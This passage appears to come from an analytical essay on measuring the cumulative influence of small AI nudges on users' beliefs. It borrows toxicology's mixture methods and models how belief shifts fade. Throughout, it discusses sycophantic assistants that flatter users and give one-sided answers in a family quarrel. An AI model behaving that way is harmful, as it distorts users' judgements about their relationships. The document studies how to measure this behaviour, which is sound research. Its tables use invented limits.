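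More and colleagues recommend replacing the no-observed-effect level with a benchmark dose. Researchers choose an effect that would matter, fit a curve to all the data, and estimate the dose that produces it, with a range of uncertainty. Researchers studying AI could similarly report that a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take, for example, between 8 and 90 replies. This is more useful than reporting "no significant effect of a single reply," because the width of the range shows how imprecise the estimate is.

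### Ten exposures at a tenth of the dose

The shape of the dose-response curve determines how far the total effect can exceed or fall short of the sum of the individual effects. The table compares three curves for ten exposures of x = 0.1 each, where x = 1 is the dose that gives a 50% effect. One curve starts slowly and then steepens, one is a straight line, and one flattens from the start.

| Response curve | Each exposure alone | Effect summation | Independent action | Dose addition |
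|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts slowly: x²/(1+x²) | 1% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Straight line: x/2 | 5% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Flattens throughout: x/(1+x) | 9% | 91% | 61% | 50% |

Dose addition gives 50% in every row because ten tenths make one full dose. If dose addition is right, the total effect in the top row is five times the sum of the effects measured singly. In the bottom row, that sum is almost the maximum effect, about twice the actual total.

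The bottom row also shows that dose addition is the cautious choice only for some curves. It gives the highest prediction of the three models when the curve rises slowly at first, as it does for many oestrogenic chemicals, but the lowest when the curve flattens throughout. A researcher who uses it for AI nudges because regulators consider it cautious may be choosing the least cautious model.

The effect of a small dose also depends on a person's existing exposure. On the slow-starting curve, a dose of 0.1 raises the effect by 1 percentage point for someone with no other exposure, but by nearly 5 points for someone who has already had a dose of 1. *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations* (Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp, 2002) found that, in yeast, weak oestrogen mimics greatly increased the action of the natural hormone, even though each was below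 its no-observed-effect level. The equivalent for AI would be a user whose friends and family already take one side of the quarrel. A study of people with no prior opinion could underestimate the effect of an assistant's replies on that user, or overestimate it if the curve flattens.

### What is known about the curve for persuasion

In the running example, each nudge has an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, so ten nudges have a total effect of 0.2 if the effects simply add. If the effect instead grows with the logarithm of the number of nudges plus one, the total is 0.07. If it follows the slow-starting curve, with an assumed ceiling of 2 standard deviations, the total is 1.0. The largest prediction is about 14 times the smallest, and researchers cannot tell which is most accurate by studying a single nudge.

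The closest thing to a measured curve of how repeated exposures add up comes from research on the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated how true the statements were. Ratings rose roughly logarithmically with repetition, with the largest gain coming the second time people saw a statement. On a curve of that form, 27 repetitions raise ratings less than five times as much as one repetition does.

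If AI nudges behaved the same way, the running example's total after a year would be 0.17 standard deviations instead of 7.3. But Hassan and Barber repeated identical sentences within one session, about matters their participants didn't know or care about. An assistant that supports a user's account of a quarrel rarely repeats itself word for word. It gives new reasons, and it isn't obvious that a tenth new reason would add as little as a tenth repetition does.

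The wider literature on repetition doesn't establish how the effect varies with the number of repetitions. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for small-study effects. They examined many influences on the effect's size, including the delay before testing and the wording of the instructions, but not the number of repetitions.

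Experiments on AI persuasion mostly provide isolated data points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, using either one-shot messages or dialogues of several rounds. Its pooled result of 0.02 standard deviations is the difference between AI and human persuaders, not the effect of a tiny nudge, and both may have had large effects.

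*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) comes closer to comparing doses. Conversations of two to ten turns were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one study and 52% more persuasive in another. If every reply had done as much as the fixed message, the conversations should have had several times its effect, so the smaller increase could be a sign of diminishing returns. Equally, each reply could have been weaker than the full message but gained something by responding to the user. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations. Velez and colleagues found that users who had more of the persuasive conversations were no more persuaded, which also fits diminishing returns but fits just as well with the conversations having hardly any effect.

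Probability theory gives a reason to expect the effects of repeated replies to accumulate differently for different users. A rational person combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds by a factor for each one. Suppose each reply multiplies the odds that the brother lied about the money by 1.5. A user who starts out 5% sure is 7% sure after one reply and 75% sure after ten, but adding the first increase ten times would predict only 28%. A user who starts at 50% reaches 60% after one reply and 98% after ten, but the same addition would predict an impossible 150%. Adding up single-reply effects therefore underestimates the total effect on a user who starts out doubtful and overestimates it for one who starts out undecided.

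A careful user would count ten replies from an assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel as little more than one piece of evidence, because the replies aren't independent. Users who mistake agreement for evidence, like those in Batista and Griffiths's model, would count all ten. So how the effect on beliefs grows with the number of replies may depend partly on whether users realise where the agreement comes from.

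### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

In the yeast and fish experiments, all the chemicals pushed the measured response upwards. Beliefs move in both directions, however, and an assistant may support a user one day and challenge them the next. Toxicologists use the term "masking" when components of a mixture have opposite effects on the same organ and diminish each other. The chemical evidence suggests that it may be too simple to extend dose addition by giving opposing nudges negative doses. *Competitive Androgen Receptor Antagonism as a Factor Determining the Predictability* reports that dose addition accurately predicted the combined effect of eight pesticides that only blocked the male hormone receptor. The effects of two other mixtures, which contained pesticides that could also activate the receptor, were somewhat smaller than predicted.

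A related problem is that some kinds of nudge may have a ceiling. Moving a story up a feed may make its subject seem important, but perhaps no number of these moves would reverse a firm conviction. For such a nudge, the term D in the formula, the amount that would produce the whole effect alone, doesn't exist. Howard, Schlezinger and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Concentration Addition Predicts Joint Effects of Aryl Hydrocarbon Receptor Agonists*, tested an extended model for chemicals with this limitation, so the problem can in principle be overcome. To use their model, though, a researcher would need to know the ceiling for each kind of nudge.

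Independent action is also hard to apply, because it requires a yes-or-no outcome and chances that are independent from one reply to the next. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of leading a user to break off contact with their brother. The model predicts that 39% of users will do so within fifty replies. But if the same susceptible 1% of users are the ones affected every time, the total stays at 1%. Susceptibility to persuasion surely varies between people, and a one-reply experiment can't distinguish the two cases because it would find 1% in both.

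All three formulas give the same result whatever order the effects come in. That was reasonable for the fish, which were exposed to all five chemicals at once. But nudges come one after another, and the effect of an early one may fade before a later one arrives. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an average effect of 12.9 percentage points had fallen to 1.9 when researchers asked again, typically ten months later. Early nudges may also change how people respond to later ones. Ye and colleagues found that the size of the illusory truth effect depended on what people were doing when they first saw a statement and whether anything at the time indicated that it was true or false. An assistant that opens with "I've only heard your side" might therefore weaken the influence of its next twenty replies, while the same sentence in the last reply might have very little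 effect.

People can also resist repeated nudges, which could make the response fall as the dose rises. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within a newspaper interview. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. If suspicion outweighs the effect of repetition after a certain number of nudges, a user could hold the same belief after five nudges as after forty, and dose addition would have no single dose to put in the formula. The standard benchmark-dose models would miss the reversal too, because in all of them the response moves in only one direction as the dose rises. Suspicion is perhaps less likely with sycophantic replies than with open argument, since people have little reason to resist being told that they are right.

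The most serious difference is that each nudge depends partly on the user's reaction to the last. For example, someone who objects to a reply may get an apology and a different argument. Brian and colleagues can apply dose addition only because they know how much of each chemical is in the tank, whereas nobody can list a user's next fifty nudges in advance. A researcher can list them afterwards from the chat history, but their number and direction partly reflect how persuadable the user was.

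One way around this is to treat a whole conversation, or a week of ordinary use, as one dose and measure its effect, rather than starting from single replies. Howard and Webster suggest a similar approach for complex mixtures such as human blood serum, using a biological test to measure the combined activity directly without first working out what each ingredient contributes. For AI, the measurement would include the effects of order, resistance and the user's own choice of questions, though the result would apply only to users and assistants similar to those in the study. Researchers would still need to test at least two amounts of use, such as one week and six weeks, alongside a comparison group with none. With only one amount, they could not tell whether the effect grows steadily, starts slowly or levels off early.

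## Listing, grouping and weighting the nudges

An experiment that treats a whole week of use as one dose can show that a user's view of their brother has changed, but not whether the chat answers, the constant agreement or the order of a feed changed it. A developer who wants to reduce the influence needs to know this, and so does anyone assessing an untested combination of products.

Cumulative risk assessment has a procedure for this. Assessors choose a harm and a group of people to study, group everything that contributes to that harm, and estimate how much of each contributor reaches those people. They then weight each amount by potency, add the weighted amounts and compare the total with a limit.

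### How EPA added up the phthalates

Phthalates make plastics flexible, and people take them in from food packaging, cosmetics, flooring and household dust. In 2023, EPA's *Cumulative Risk Assessment Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* proposed assessing certain phthalates together because they have similar effects and are found together in people's bodies. Until then, the agency had assessed chemicals one at a time under that law. EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis*, finalised in December 2025, covers six phthalates.

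EPA grouped the chemicals by their effects. In rats exposed before birth, all six disrupt the development of the male reproductive system. EPA left out a seventh, diisodecyl phthalate, because it lacks this effect, even though it belongs to the same chemical family.

The agency then needed one outcome that it could compare across all six chemicals. It chose the amount of testosterone made by the fetal testes, which drops early in the process that leads to malformations of the penis. Several laboratories had measured it in similar ways for all six. The agency had also considered using the malformations themselves, but its scientific advisers warned that these appear only above a certain exposure and would be very hard to model at low doses. Another option was nipples that persist in male pups, but studies had reported these in incompatible ways.

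To compare potencies, EPA pooled the rat studies and estimated the dose of each phthalate that cuts testosterone by 40%. That dose is 149 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day for dibutyl phthalate (DBP) and 699 for diisononyl phthalate (DINP). EPA uses DBP as the reference chemical because it has the best data at low doses, so DINP's relative potency factor is 149/699, or 0.21.

A 40% drop is far larger than any EPA would accept, but for two of the six chemicals, EPA could not estimate the dose that causes a 5% drop from the pooled data. Where EPA could calculate the factors at both levels, they were nearly the same. For example, the factor for di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP) was 0.82 at 5% and 0.84 at 40%.

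EPA estimated people's intake of each chemical from the breakdown products in urine samples from a national health survey in 2017 and 2018. The table shows the sum for boys aged three to five, who had the highest exposure. It uses the 95th percentile of intake for each chemical, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Phthalate | Intake | Potency factor | DBP equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
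| Dibutyl (DBP) | 2.02 | 1 | 2.02 |
| Di(2-ethylhexyl) (DEHP) | 6.44 | 0.84 | 5.41 |
| Butyl benzyl (BBP) | 2.46 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Diisobutyl (DIBP) | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| Diisononyl (DINP) | 4.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Total | | | 10.8 |

The boys took in more than twice as much DINP as DBP, but DINP adds only half as much to the total. The sixth chemical, dicyclohexyl phthalate (DCHP), is missing because the survey stopped testing for it after 2010, when it was detectable in only about 4% of adults' samples.

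EPA took a cautious estimate of the dose of DBP that lowers testosterone by 5% in rats and converted it to a human dose of 2,100 micrograms. Dividing that by these boys' total of 10.8 gives a margin of 194. EPA regards a margin below 30 as a concern, so the boys had used up 15.5% (30/194) of what it calls the "risk cup". It concluded that everyday exposure to the five chemicals does not put most of the US population at risk.

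Everyday exposure can still matter to someone who is already close to the limit. In one of EPA's worked examples, a woman who applies paint containing DCHP has a margin of exposure of 31 from her job alone. Adding the phthalates she gets from everywhere else lowers it to 29, below the threshold of 30.

EPA did not use that figure in its decision on DCHP because it had more confidence in a reference dose taken from DCHP's own studies than in the chemical's potency factor. With that dose, the combined margin is 51. The choice of method changed the margin by 22 points, while adding the other phthalates changed it by two.

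### What came of it, and what critics said

On December 31, EPA (2025) announced that it would regulate dozens of uses of five phthalates. The planned rules address risks to workers and the environment but not to the general public, according to *EPA to boost worker — not consumer — protections for phthalates* (Borst, 2026). JD Supra's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates* lists five uses of DBP that contribute to the risk to workers, and two each for BBP and DCHP. For every chemical except DIBP, EPA linked fewer uses to that risk than it had in its drafts, according to AIHA's *EPA to Regulate Uses of Five Phthalates* (2026).

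Adding the phthalates together may have changed few of these findings. In EPA's example of recycling workers exposed to DEHP, the margin was already 22 before the agency added any other phthalates, and it was 21 afterwards.

Axelrad, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians on the Cumulative Risk Analysis*, supported the draft's choice of testosterone and its potency factors, but their main objection was to its exposure data. In the urine survey, the 95th percentile of DINP intake among women was 5.6 micrograms per kilogram per day, but EPA's draft estimates for people exposed to carpet backing were well above 10. EPA's scientific advisers agreed that a survey of about 5,000 people a year cannot represent small, heavily exposed groups.

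EPA also added general background exposure to the exposure from one phthalate in one regulated use at a time. Axelrad and colleagues observe that this assumes nobody is exposed to two phthalates from two such uses, although people often use several products while decorating or cleaning. EPA had written in the draft that workplaces vary too much for a robust estimate of combined exposure, and it kept that position in the final analysis.

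The critics also wanted the group to include stress during pregnancy and pesticides that act on the same hormones. They argued that EPA should prefer a chemical's own reference dose only where that gives more protection, but the final analysis did the opposite for DCHP.

### Which nudges belong on the list

An evaluator studying an assistant used by people who are quarrelling with a relative might measure how much the user blames the relative, on a scale from 0 to 100, over six weeks. The choice of period needs a reason. EPA concentrated on short, recent exposures because phthalates leave the body within hours and a single dose at a critical stage of pregnancy can do damage. Similarly, if the user must decide by Friday whether to invite the relative to a wedding, that week's replies may matter more than those from the previous six months.

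The list should contain everything that could affect this outcome, whatever product it comes from. Besides the assistant's answers, it might include a feed that puts posts about "toxic" relatives at the top and a writing tool that suggests colder wording for a message to the brother. Unearned praise for the user's cooking doesn't belong on the list, even if the same model produces it for the same reason. Grouping outputs by product or model could include some that don't affect this outcome and miss others that do, though it would probably be easier for a developer. Grouping phthalates by chemical family has the same problem, because it would include the seventh, which lacks the effect in question, and leave out the pesticides.

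The user's friends also take sides, and their influence is a little like the stress that EPA's critics wanted to include. An evaluator should record what the friends say as background, without attributing it to AI, because existing influences can change the effect of a further nudge.

A single reply can be both a one-sided answer and an unearned agreement, whereas a chemical such as DBP cannot also be DINP. Counting the reply under both headings would inflate the total if the potency of one-sided answers came from an experiment in which those answers also agreed with the user. The evaluator has to define the kinds of nudge so that each reply falls into only one, and measure potency using the same definitions.

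### Counting what reached the screen

The list of suggestions that users accepted can miss most of their exposure, though it is the easiest record for a company to use. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about disputed issues such as the death penalty. Some participants had a writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes were closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had written without it. This was true even of participants who had accepted none of its suggestions.

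A log of accepted suggestions would record no exposure for participants who accepted none. These participants were not a random sample, since people choose whether to accept a suggestion. But if they were mainly people who disagreed with the assistant, this selection would tend to hide a shift towards its position rather than create the appearance of one. Asking users which suggestions influenced them would not recover the missing exposure either, because most participants did not notice the bias.

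An evaluator should count everything that appeared on the user's screen and leave out anything that didn't, such as posts further down a feed than the user scrolled. Users may not read everything that appears, so an evaluator might also record how long each item stayed on the screen.

No usage log can capture a person's exposure to nudges from every source at once, as a urine test does for phthalates. A company that runs a chat assistant has records of its own replies but not of the feed that the same person scrolls through on another company's app, so its estimate of that person's total exposure will usually be too low.

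Averages also cause problems, as they did for EPA. Suppose 95 of every 100 users see two relevant nudges a week and the other five see 60. The average is about five, which doesn't describe either group. An evaluator should report the heaviest users' exposure separately and, if possible, study those users directly, because a sample of ordinary users will contain very few of them.

### Measuring potency on a common scale

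To weight the listed nudges by how much each kind contributes, an evaluator needs to choose a reference nudge, such as a one-sided answer, and measure every other kind against it, using the same outcome and similar users. If a one-sided answer raises users' blame of the brother by 0.04 standard deviations and an unearned agreement raises it by 0.02, the agreement has a relative potency factor of 0.5.

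Nobody could build such a table from the experiments published so far. Cheng and colleagues measured how far people thought they were in the right, Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities, and Velez and colleagues measured support for a basic income. Dividing one of these effects by another would be like comparing one phthalate's effect on testosterone with another's effect on the liver. The experiments also used whole conversations, so even if they had measured the same outcome, their results wouldn't give the potency of a single reply.

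Potency also depends on format. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that similar text influenced people less when it was shown as a fixed passage than when it appeared as suggestions while they wrote. An evaluator therefore can't measure an argument's potency in one format and apply the result to others.

Ordinary answers may have a potency above zero even when nobody designed them to persuade. The sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues tested something close to this by having people read about episodes of twentieth-century American protest, either in summaries written by an AI model or in text from Wikipedia. Readers of the AI's default summaries expressed more liberal opinions than readers of the Wikipedia text, although nobody had instructed the model to take a side in those summaries.

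The result shows that an answer can move opinion without any persuasive intent. But it measures the AI summary's potency only relative to Wikipedia, and it doesn't show which of the two was closer to a fair account. Compared with reading nothing, the effect might be larger, smaller or even in the opposite direction. In the rat studies, the obvious baseline was an animal that had received no phthalate. When the nudge is information, an evaluator has to choose either no answer or some other answer as the baseline, and should use the same baseline for every kind of nudge in the table.

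Measuring weak nudges one at a time is usually impractical. If reordering a feed once shifts blame by 0.008 standard deviations, even an experiment as large as that of Velez and colleagues, with a margin of error of 0.035, would almost certainly fail to detect it. An evaluator could instead adapt EPA's use of the 40% response by giving one group enough one-sided answers to produce a clearly measurable shift, then finding how many slanted orderings produce the same shift in another group. Dividing the number of answers by the number of orderings gives the factor for each ordering. If five orderings produce the same shift as one answer, the factor is 0.2.

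This assumes that the ratio is the same for small numbers of nudges. EPA was able to check the equivalent assumption for some of its chemicals, and an evaluator should check this one with at least one smaller target shift. People may tire of repeated agreement sooner than of new arguments, in which case the factor for agreement would fall as the number of nudges rises.

### A week of nudges

Suppose that in one week a user receives two one-sided answers, six unearned agreements and 20 slanted feed orderings, all of which encourage the user to blame the brother. The table uses the potency factors from the examples above, and the weekly limits are also invented.

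| Kind of nudge | Number shown | Potency factor | Reference units | Weekly limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Unearned agreement | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Slanted ordering | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 1.8 |

The orderings are the weakest kind of nudge, but they contribute the most to the total because there are so many of them. The total of nine units measures the dose. If dose addition holds, this week's nudges should move the user's beliefs as far as nine one-sided answers would, but the evaluator still needs to know how far that is.

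The last column gives the *hazard index*, which is calculated by dividing each exposure by its own limit and adding the results. No kind of nudge exceeds its limit, so an evaluator who checked them separately would pass all three. But the index is 1.8, and any value above 1 means that the combined exposure exceeds what the limits were meant to allow. The index doesn't measure how much harm the user has suffered, or show that there was any.

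In this example, both methods give the same answer because each limit is equivalent to five reference units (25 orderings at 0.2 each, for instance), and nine units is 1.8 times five. They can disagree when the limits are set on different grounds. Suppose the company had set the limit for orderings at 100 because it found that users began to complain about the feed at that point. The index would fall to 1.2, although the user had seen the same nudges. EPA's two margins for DCHP similarly differed because the chemical's own reference dose did not match its potency factor.

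Axelrad and colleagues prefer potency factors to a hazard index because the result is a dose in meaningful units. Potency factors seem right for AI as well, because an evaluator can report a dose of nine reference units, for example, even though accepted limits do not yet exist.

### When nudges push in opposite directions

Now suppose the feed favours posts about reconciliation, so the 20 orderings encourage the user to forgive the brother. Counting them as negative gives a net total of 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 unit. The gross total, which ignores direction, is still 9 units.

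EPA's assessment avoids this problem because the six phthalates it groups together all lower testosterone, a dose cannot be less than zero, and the limit is meant to prevent harm in only one direction. If another contaminant raised testosterone, a regulator would be unlikely to let one manufacturer's pollution offset another's. Beliefs, however, can go wrong in either direction. A user may blame the brother too much or too little, so a net limit of five units would have to allow any total from −5 to +5.

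The net total is the better guide to where the user's belief will end up if opposing nudges cancel, but they may not. A user who is angry with the brother might scroll past the posts about reconciliation and read every reply that agrees with the complaint. The orderings would then have less than their assumed potency of 0.2, and the true net total would be higher than one.

The gross total shows how much the net total depends on opposing influences staying in balance. If the user stops opening the feed, the net total jumps from one unit to five, although the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. A user who saw only a single one-sided answer all week would also have a net total of one, but would have no opposing influence whose loss could raise it. Reporting both totals distinguishes the two users.

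To measure sycophancy, an evaluator should record whether each nudge pushes the user towards or away from blaming the brother, and whether it pushes towards or away from what the user already thought. With only the first record, nudges that push different users in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

### Leaving room for the rest of the mixture

All these calculations require a list of components, which is often unavailable. A company that registers a new chemical in Europe doesn't know which other chemicals are already in its customers' blood. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, note that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects observed in samples from people and the environment. They want the European Union to add a general safety factor, known as a mixture assessment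 factor or mixture allocation factor, to REACH, its main law on industrial chemicals.

Under REACH, a company divides the expected exposure to a chemical by the chemical's limit, and the result must not exceed 1. With a factor of 5, the result could not exceed 0.2. A chemical at 0.1 would be unaffected, while one at 0.7 would need lower emissions or other controls. A mixture of five chemicals, each at or below 0.2, would total at most 1. Real mixtures contain many more than five, but most of their components add so little to the total that the factor can be much smaller than the number of chemicals.

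Backhaus and colleagues argue that the safety margins already built into chemical limits barely cover the uncertainties about single substances and were never meant to cover mixtures. They cite an assessment of chemicals linked to declining sperm quality, in which combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total. They say that with a general factor, regulators would not have to assess separate mixtures for each of tens of thousands of chemicals, though they accept that this adds uncertainty.

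Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, opposes the idea. Its *Action 6* says the factor would make many substances "unsafe on paper" when they pose no real concern, and that companies would withdraw some from the market. It cites a study Cefic commissioned of chemicals in rivers and other surface waters. About 10% of samples showed a possible concern from combined exposure, and existing checks on single substances would have caught about half of those. In the rest, a few substances dominated, and Cefic says other laws already largely control these.

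By these figures, about one sample in twenty would pass every single-substance check and still raise a concern about the mixture. Whether that is a small number depends on how serious the concern is. The study covers water, not people, and Cefic considers the existing data on people too poor to justify new rules. Backhaus and colleagues think the lack of data supports the opposite conclusion, that regulators who can't identify a mixture should allow for it, and that they can adjust the factor as the data improve.

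They suggest starting with a factor of 5, the bottom of the range under discussion, which goes up to 100. When their paper appeared in November 2025, the factor was still a proposal for a coming revision of REACH. Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and more than 250 academic scientists had explicitly supported it.

AI evaluators could easily copy the arithmetic. In the hypothetical week, a factor of 3 would cut the limits to a single one-sided answer, three unearned agreements and eight slanted orderings. Even a user who received all of these would have a hazard index of 0.82.

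Such a factor makes most sense for people who use several companies' products. The developer of a chat assistant cannot know what a user's feed or writing tool is doing, so it could aim to stay within a fifth of whatever total influence seems acceptable. It has less reason to apply a factor to different kinds of nudge within its own product, because it can record them all and add them up. A fixed factor there would limit each kind of nudge as tightly for a user who sees only one kind as for a user who sees all three.

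The number of kinds of nudge also depends partly on how people choose to divide them. DBP is a definite substance, but a developer could split "unearned agreement" into agreement about facts and agreement about feelings, and claim a separate limit for each. A factor based on the number of kinds would have to rise with each split to keep the developer's total allowance from growing.

Tighter limits are also harder to test. An experiment's margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so testing a limit one fifth as large with the same relative precision takes 25 times as many people. An experiment with 2,566 participants, like Velez and colleagues', would need about 64,000. Somebody would also have to set the original limits first. EPA could start from the dose that lowers a rat's testosterone by 5%, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for a change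 in a user's opinion of their brother.

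## Modelling how shifts fade, persist or reinforce themselves

The hypothetical week of one-sided answers, unearned agreements and slanted feed orderings added up to nine units of dose, whether the user saw them all on Monday or a few each day. But if the effects of Monday's nudges have worn off by Sunday, that total is a poor guide to what the user believes on Sunday. Over several months, the total change in belief depends heavily on how fast each shift fades and whether the assistant keeps renewing it.

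### Fading puts a ceiling on the total

The simplest model needs two numbers. Each day, the user keeps a fraction r of the existing shift and receives a new push p:

tomorrow's shift = r × today's shift + p

The shift is the distance between the user's belief and where it would have been without any nudges. In the running example, p is 0.02 standard deviations. Suppose the *half-life*, the time in which half of a shift fades, is one day, so r is 0.5. The shift is 0.02 after the first nudge, 0.03 after the second and 0.035 after the third. It never gets past 0.04, because a shift of that size would lose 0.02 in a day, which is as much as the next nudge adds. The level of a drug in the blood plateaus for the same reason when a patient takes one pill a day.

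In general, the shift levels off at p/(1 − r). The table gives the running example's total, in standard deviations, for several half-lives.

| Half-life | r | After 7 days | After 30 days | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 days | 0.906 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 30 days | 0.977 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| No fading | 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 | None |

Lengthening the half-life from seven days to thirty raises the final level about as much as making every nudge four times as strong. After one week, however, the seven-day and thirty-day rows differ by less than 0.03, so even an experiment as precise as the one by Velez and colleagues, with its margin of error of 0.035, would probably not detect the difference. Slower fading also means the shift takes longer to approach its final level, reaching half of it after one half-life and three quarters after two.

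Simply adding up the shifts gave an absurd total of 7.3 standard deviations after a year. When each shift has a half-life of thirty days or less, the total stays below 0.9, even if users never tire of the nudges or resist them.

### How long measured shifts have lasted

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying the after-effects of AI use, argues that researchers should measure whether shifts persist instead of assuming they do from a test given straight after a conversation. The few who have measured this report very different results. At one extreme, the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had shrunk to near zero by the next task.

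Shifts faded much more slowly in an experiment on moral judgement. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from fixed moral rules and another that reasoned from whatever produces the most well-being overall. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots, in about 49 exchanges, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged them alone once more.

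The researchers estimated from these judgements how strongly each person relied on rules and, separately, on consequences. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in reliance on rules and 0.98 in reliance on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the effects decayed only slightly and that participants had internalised the arguments, which seems too strong. The rule-based group's reliance on rules fell significantly over the two weeks. The other group's reliance on consequences did not fall significantly, but that group had only 64 people, so a real decline could easily have gone undetected. Participants also judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

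The best evidence on political opinions comes from two experiments with British adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covered 2,782 people five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3), while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

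In a side test before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The table compares these results. The last column shows the half-life each would imply if shifts faded at a constant rate.

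| Experiment | Outcome | Time until follow-up | Share remaining | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Reliance on rules | 2 weeks | 59% | 18 days |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reliance on consequences | 2 weeks | 74% | 33 days |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 29 days |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
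| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Political opinions | About 10 months | 14% | About 3½ months |

The first four rows have fairly consistent half-lives of roughly three to five weeks, but the last row does not fit them. If political opinions had a half-life of 24 days, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about two thousandths of a point in ten months. Even the bottom of the margin of error, 0.4 points, implies a half-life of about two months. The two political experiments used different AI models and issues, which may explain some of the gap. But the more likely explanation is that fading slows down, with most of a shift disappearing within weeks and a small part lasting much longer.

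### Passing remarks and lasting skills

All the half-lives in the table come from conversations devoted to the topic. The effect of a passing remark may fade faster. Velez and colleagues' main experiment relied on such remarks. Its effect was 0.034 standard deviations overall, 0.059 among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the seven days before the survey, and 0.099 among those with an opening in the 24 hours before it. A half-life of a few days would produce this pattern, but the comparison is only suggestive, because people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from everyone else.

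It would also explain why the weekly surveys showed no build-up. Users received a mention of basic income every 19 to 31 days on average. With a half-life of seven days, more than four fifths of a mention's effect would have faded before the next one arrived. The experiment therefore can't show whether daily nudges would accumulate.

Persistence also depends on the outcome measured. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* describes an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, they still held fewer misconceptions than people who had been given a neutral AI dialogue. But correcting a belief does not necessarily improve the judgement behind it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants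 judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

The chatbot's help raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. At the start of the session, before any help, their accuracy had fallen by 6.8 points over the same period, with a margin of error running from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot partly explains the larger fall, and that people recover between sessions. The study had no group that worked without the chatbot, so the researchers cannot rule out that participants lost interest over the month.

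Participants also rated two items from the previous session again, which could have shown how long a corrected belief lasts, but Rani and colleagues left these ratings out of their analysis. The chatbot changed people's minds about particular news items, but they became no better at judging new ones, so an evaluator can't use a half-life measured for one outcome to model another.

### A small part that stays

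If a small part of each shift lasts much longer than the rest, it can eventually make up most of the total. Suppose nine tenths of every nudge in the running example has a half-life of seven days and the remaining tenth has a half-life of a year. After 30 days, the total is 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 if all of it had a seven-day half-life. After a year, the total is 0.72 compared with 0.21, and the slow-fading tenth accounts for nearly three quarters of the 0.72.

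A month-long trial could barely distinguish these two cases. Measuring again after a *washout*, a period without exposure, would help because most of the fast part would be gone. After four weeks, a sixteenth of the fast part would remain, along with almost all of the slow part.

Some shifts may stop fading because the user has acted on them. A user who has told their brother not to come to the wedding may feel less angry a month later, but the brother's reaction could give them new reasons to stay apart.

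### An assistant that echoes the user

So far, the push has been the same whatever the user believes. A feed that favours one side of a dispute has this kind of *fixed slant*. A sycophantic assistant behaves differently, because the direction and strength of its push depend on the user's current view. The model can represent this *echo* with another term, g:

tomorrow's shift = (r + g) × today's shift + p

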